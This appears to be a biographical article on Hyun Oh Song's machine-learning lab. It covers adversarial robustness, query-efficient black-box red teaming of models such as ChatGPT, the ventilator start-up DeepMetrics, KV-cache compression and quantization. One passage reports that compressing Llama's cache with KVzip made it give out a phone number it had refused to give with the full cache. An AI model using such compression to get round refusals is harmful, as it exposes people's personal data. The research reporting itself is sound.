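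Seungyong Moon and Gaon An, the joint first authors of the 2019 attack, also worked with Song on a defence. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (2022) considers an attacker who intercepts a photograph on its way to a website. Their method slightly alters the photograph before the user uploads it, searching for a version that the classifier would still get right after the attacker's most harmful small change. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the altered images were harder to attack. The method can only help if the user applies it before the attacker gets the photograph.

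The lab then applied Bayesian optimization to red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, so that developers can fix the problems. Trying every input in a large pool takes many queries and makes no use of earlier answers. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Deokjae Lee and colleagues, including Song, used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. They updated it with the model's answers and used it to choose or edit further inputs, while favouring variety among the failures. With the same number of queries, they found more failures, of more kinds, than the methods they compared it with. The lab reports that the approach found failures in ChatGPT and in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion.

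### Mixing images and learning from preferences

Song's group also used combinatorial optimization to create training data. Mixup, a common technique, blends two training images and their labels into a new example, which helps a network handle images it has not seen. A careless blend can hide the parts that identify an object. In *Co-Mixup* (2021), Jang-Hyun Kim, Wonho Choo, Hosan Jeong and Song chose the mixtures for a whole batch together. Their method is designed to keep the most informative regions of each image and penalizes mixtures that resemble one another. The penalty is supermodular, the reverse of submodular, which means that an addition increases it at least as much in a larger set as in a smaller one. The researchers reported better accuracy on new images than earlier mixup methods achieved. The International Conference on Learning Representations chose the paper as one of 53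 oral presentations from 2,997 submissions.

The lab also worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. When a reward is hard to define, people can compare pairs of attempts and say which they prefer. The usual method trains a reward model to predict these preferences, then trains the program to score well on that model, so errors in the model carry over to the program. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), Gaon An, Junhyeok Lee and colleagues, including Song, trained the program without a reward model, to make its choices closer to the preferred attempts than to the rejected ones. On complex control tasks, their method did better than methods that learned from the true reward, when all of them used only a fixed record of past behaviour.

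### DeepMetrics

In 2020 Song and doctors from Seoul National University Hospital co-founded DeepMetrics, which develops software for intensive-care equipment. In a job notice that September, DeepMetrics (2020) described itself as a spin-off of Song's lab and named two of the doctors, Lee Hyung-chul and Ko Young-il. Lee was in charge of AI at the hospital's information office, and Ko worked in hematology and oncology.

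DeepMetrics raised 1.5 billion won in seed funding in 2021 from Kakao Ventures, Shinhan Capital and IMM Investment. Kang reported the investment that July in *Kakao Ventures Makes Seed Investment in Medical AI Company 'DeepMetrix'*, which identified Song as chief executive. At the time, the company was working on software to estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse sensor and to detect irregular heartbeats. Government research grants brought its total funding to about 3 billion won.

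By February 2023 DeepMetrics's main project was a system that used combinatorial optimization and reinforcement learning to control ventilators. DeepMetrics (2023) said it wanted the system to match the hospital's respiratory specialists and planned to license it to ventilator manufacturers. It also said Song wrote code and inspected raw data alongside the staff. Han (2025), in *채용공고*, a job notice for the company, described plans to automate drug pumps and kidney-support machines as well, and mentioned a dataset of about 10,000 intensive-care patients. Han named Song as a co-founder but did not say whether Song was still chief executive.

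These accounts of the technology come from DeepMetrics and include no results from patients. In November 2025 the company was still recruiting a researcher to design clinical studies and publish them in medical journals. The evidence from outside the company is commercial. Investors have backed it, and in August 2026 the ventilator manufacturer Mek ICS said it had signed an agreement with DeepMetrics to develop technology for optimal ventilator operation. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Mek ICS Secures Exclusive Rights*, Mek ICS also licensed software that predicts low blood oxygen, but that software came from the hospital, not DeepMetrics.

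## Language model efficiency and the lab today, 2024 to 2026

Song now describes their research as work on the efficiency of large language models, grounded in combinatorial optimization and algorithms. Running such a model takes memory for its weights and for the text it is processing. Since 2024, Song's lab has published ways to reduce both uses of memory.

### The KV cache

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each layer of the model computes a key and a value for every token, which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the layer compares another list, the query, with the keys of all the earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more attention its token gets, meaning its value has more weight in the result. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the program running the model stores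 them for reuse in what is called the KV cache.

Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and a 16-bit number takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs

32 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or about 131 kilobytes. A text of 170,000 tokens takes about 22 GB, which is more than the 16 GB or so that the model's 8 billion weights take. Keeping 30% of the cache would reduce it to about 6.7 GB. It would also save time, because the model has to read through the cache for every token it writes.

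The lab's first method for shrinking the cache was meant for long conversations. In *Compressed Context Memory For Online Language Model Interaction*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2023) added a special token after each exchange and trained the model to compress the exchange into that token's keys and values. The program could then discard the exchange's other keys and values. One version kept a separate memory of each exchange, while the other averaged the memories into one of fixed size.

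Retraining the whole model for this task could teach it to answer the training questions without using the memory. When Kim and colleagues tried it, the loss without any context fell from 2.69 to 1.84 on the training data but stayed at 2.59 on the test data. They therefore left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights that affected only the special tokens.

In a test of learning new tasks from examples, the full cache held 800 tokens and gave 70.8% accuracy. Separate memories took 128 tokens and gave 70.0%, and the averaged memory took 8 tokens and gave 69.6%. The smaller caches let one graphics processor handle many more requests at once, raising its output from 5.3 answers a second to 24.4 with separate memories and 69.9 with the averaged memory. Overall, Kim and colleagues reported matching the full cache with a fifth of the memory. The paper appeared at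 the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. The method's main practical drawback is that the extra weights have to be trained for each model.

### KVzip

*KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compresses the cache without training. Earlier methods could do this too, but they usually kept the key-value pairs that mattered for the current question. If a user asks several questions about one contract, the pairs kept for the first may be the wrong ones for the second. The model then has to process the contract again for each question or answer the later ones less accurately.

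KVzip chooses the pairs before anyone has asked a question. Kim and colleagues reasoned that a cache from which the model can reproduce the whole text should also be good enough for answering questions about it. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads the text and builds the full cache as usual. This stage is called prefill.
2. The program gives the model the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the text itself. The model does not have to write the text out, so it can process many tokens at once.
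3. For each pair in the original cache, the program records the most attention that the pair receives from any token in this second pass.
4. The program ranks the pairs from all layers together and deletes those with the lowest scores.

If Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i of the second pass gives to stored pair j, the score of the pair is

sⱼ = maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ.

In an invented example, three tokens give pair A attention of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.01, and pair B 0.20, 0.22 and 0.21. B has the higher average, but A would rank first because its maximum is higher. A pair needed for one detail, such as a digit in a phone number, can therefore be kept even if the model hardly uses it elsewhere.

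A complete table of attention values for a long text would be enormous, so the program scores the text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. This keeps the extra memory below 2%.

Kim and colleagues checked whether repetition was a good stand-in for other tasks. Pairs that received a lot of attention when the model answered questions, summarized or solved a maths problem usually also received a lot during repetition. But the model relied on rather different pairs to answer two questions about the same text. Repeating only the first or last tenth of the text gave worse results than repeating all of it.

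Choosing which pairs to keep is a combinatorial problem, but KVzip solves it more crudely than Song's earlier methods did. It ranks each pair separately, without checking whether two high-scoring pairs carry the same information. The greedy selection in Song's 2014 work on object detection accounted for such overlap. A simple sort is appealing, though, when each text has millions of pairs to rank.

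### Results and costs

Kim and colleagues tested KVzip on models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used 12 datasets covering question answering, retrieval, mathematical reasoning and code comprehension, with texts of up to 170,000 tokens. KVzip made the cache three to four times smaller and roughly halved the time spent on attention while the model generated text. The reduction in total response time is smaller because the model also does other work for each token.

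The amount the cache could shrink depended on the task. Qwen2.5-7B stayed accurate on most retrieval tasks, with one exception, when KVzip kept 30% of the cache. Some tasks with repetitive text needed only 10%. Rival methods lost accuracy on retrieval even when they kept 90%, but they were designed to compress the cache for a known question and were tested here without one. SnapKV, one of the rivals, remained accurate when it could process the text again for every question. The comparison therefore supports KVzip for caches that serve many questions, but provides little evidence about which method is best for a single question.

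A press release about KVzip said its compression caused no loss of accuracy. The paper claims "negligible performance loss", which fits the results better.

KVzip can also be combined with quantization, which saves memory and time by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a text of 124,000 tokens, using 4 bits per number instead of 16 and deleting 70% of the pairs cut the cache from 16.3 GB to 1.2 GB.

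The main drawback is the second pass, which takes about twice as long as prefill. The extra time is reasonable for a document that many people will ask about, but not for a single short question. Kim and colleagues offered a faster version that scores parts of the model once, in under a minute, and applies the result to every text. This version adds no delay later but cannot compress the cache as far.

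Kim and colleagues also found a side effect that accuracy tests would miss. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a text containing a person's phone number and asked for the number. The model refused to provide personal contact information when it had the full cache, but gave the number when it had only 40% of the cache. KVzip keeps what the model needs to repeat a text, and in this case it apparently discarded something that contributed to the refusal. They thought the practical risk might be limited, because people who store a text for a model usually intend the model to use it. They presented only one example, so it is unclear how often compression weakens refusals.

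The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems selected the paper as one of 77 oral presentations from 21,575 submissions in 2025.

### Avoiding the second pass

In January 2026, Jang-Hyun Kim, KVzip's first author, published a faster version with two researchers at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER. Song was not a coauthor. *Fast KVzip* (Kim, Han and Yun, 2026) adds a small network to each layer and trains it to predict the scores KVzip would assign. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 14 billion weights. For a text of 170,000 tokens, prefill with compression was about five times faster than with KVzip. Accuracy stayed close to that of the full cache when 30 to 40% of the pairs were kept.

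Two European teams reduced the computation without training anything. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) estimates the scores from queries and keys already computed during prefill. The main obstacle was that queries and keys also encode a token's position, and a repeated token comes later in the sequence than the original. Correcting for this shift raised the rank correlation with KVzip's scores from about 0.31 to 0.68 on Qwen3-8B. The model still repeats the first chunk, and EchoPress uses the resulting scores to scale the other estimates.

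With 128,000 tokens on Qwen3-8B, prefill took about 35 seconds, to which KVzip added 77.0 seconds, EchoPress 3.9 and Fast KVzip 1.1. Fast KVzip's training is therefore worthwhile for anyone who uses one model heavily. On the two main benchmarks, EchoPress stayed within a point of KVzip's accuracy when both deleted between half and three quarters of the cache, and did slightly better when both deleted 90%.

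*KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) kept the second pass but made it much shorter. A test that takes little compute finds tokens whose keys stand out, and the model reprocesses only those. This took less time and memory than KVzip's full repetition, and it gave better answers when the cache was very small. The average scores below are for Qwen3-8B on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, where the full cache scored 47.2.

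| Share of cache kept | KVzip | KV² |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.1 | 33.0 |
| 5% | 22.6 | 38.3 |
| 10% | 41.6 | 43.9 |

These caches are much smaller than the roughly 30% at which KVzip reported negligible loss on most tasks, so the table does not contradict that result. It does suggest that repeating every token is wasteful, and even harmful when there is room for only a few pairs. KV² is less ready for use because its current software hides the unwanted pairs from the model without freeing the memory they occupy.

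### Fewer bits for the weights

The lab also used quantization to shrink the models themselves. At 2 bits, each weight can take only one of four values, so the choice of values matters a great deal. Many methods try to preserve each layer's output and treat all errors in it as equally bad. *GuidedQuant* (Kim, El Halabi and colleagues, 2025) counts errors more heavily if they would have a larger effect on the model's final loss. On Llama-2-7B at about 2 bits per weight, adding this to the team's own basic method reduced perplexity from 23.31 to 8.83, compared with 5.12 for the original model. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Adding it to QTIP, a stronger existing method, gave a much smaller reduction, from 6.82 to 6.11.

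In *Q-Palette*, Lee and Song (2025) asked how many bits per weight each layer should get. In theory, one more bit per weight cuts the rounding error to a quarter. If two layers are the same size but errors in one do four times as much harm, that layer should get one more bit per weight than the other, and if they do twice as much harm, it should get half a bit more. Lee and Song therefore built methods that store weights at fractional sizes, such as 2.75 bits on average. Choosing a method for each layer within a total limit on memory or running time is a version of the knapsack problem. Llama 3.1 8B quantized this way ran 36% faster than a standard quantized version and had lower perplexity.

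The lab published two papers in other areas at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) improved models that simulate a game for an agent to practise in. Its method matches pieces of each new frame to pieces of the last one so that objects do not vanish or multiply. This raised the best return on the game Craftax-classic from 67.4% to 72.5%. *Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 tasks and 13,921 chip layouts to test whether language models can turn written manufacturing rules into working scripts that check chip designs.

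### Students and collaborators

Song had eight graduate students in June 2026, according to SNU MLLAB's roster, *People*, which lists them all as "M.S./Ph.D." students. Seungyong Moon and Gaon An, who developed the 2019 adversarial attack, were still among them. The group also included Deokjae Lee, the first author of *Q-Palette*; Jinuk Kim, the first author of *GuidedQuant* and *Rule2DRC*; and Wun Hur, Youngin Kim, Junyoung Yeom and Sihun Chu. In April 2026, SNU MLLAB announced that Jinuk Kim had won a doctoral fellowship from Apple.

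Three students had completed doctorates. Jang-Hyun Kim, first author of *Co-Mixup* and both KV cache papers with Song, finished in 2025 and joined Apple's Foundation Models team in New York. Yeonwoo Jeong, Song's coauthor on the 2018 image-search paper, finished in 2024 and went to Ludo Robotics. Jaekyeom Kim finished in 2023 and went to LG AI Research in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Among the master's graduates, Wonho Choo went to the internet company Kakao and Hyoungseok Kim to the chip maker Nvidia.

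Much of the recent research involved companies. SNU MLLAB lists Google, NAVER AI Lab, Samsung and the game company Krafton as current collaborators on its *About Us* page. Sangdoo Yun of NAVER worked on both Compressed Context Memory and KVzip. Marwa El Halabi of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal and two Google researchers were coauthors of *GuidedQuant*, and Jinuk Kim did part of that work as an intern at Google. Krafton's Bumsoo Park worked on the world models, and two Samsung Electronics employees worked on the chip-design benchmark. Samsung Electronics, South Korean government programmes and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped fund KVzip.

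Song also worked with Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University, on a 2024 method for choosing batches of candidates to test in problems such as protein and molecular design. Jae W. Lee, a colleague at Seoul National University, coauthored both *KVzip* and *GuidedQuant*.

### Present role

The lab advertised for postdoctoral researchers in February 2026. In July, Song was still an associate professor and head of the lab, supervised students, and was the corresponding author of the lab's two papers at that year's machine learning conference. The latest course listed on Song's web page is an introduction to deep learning from spring 2023.

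Neither Song's web page nor the lab's website includes a statement by Song on AI risk, safety policy or regulation.
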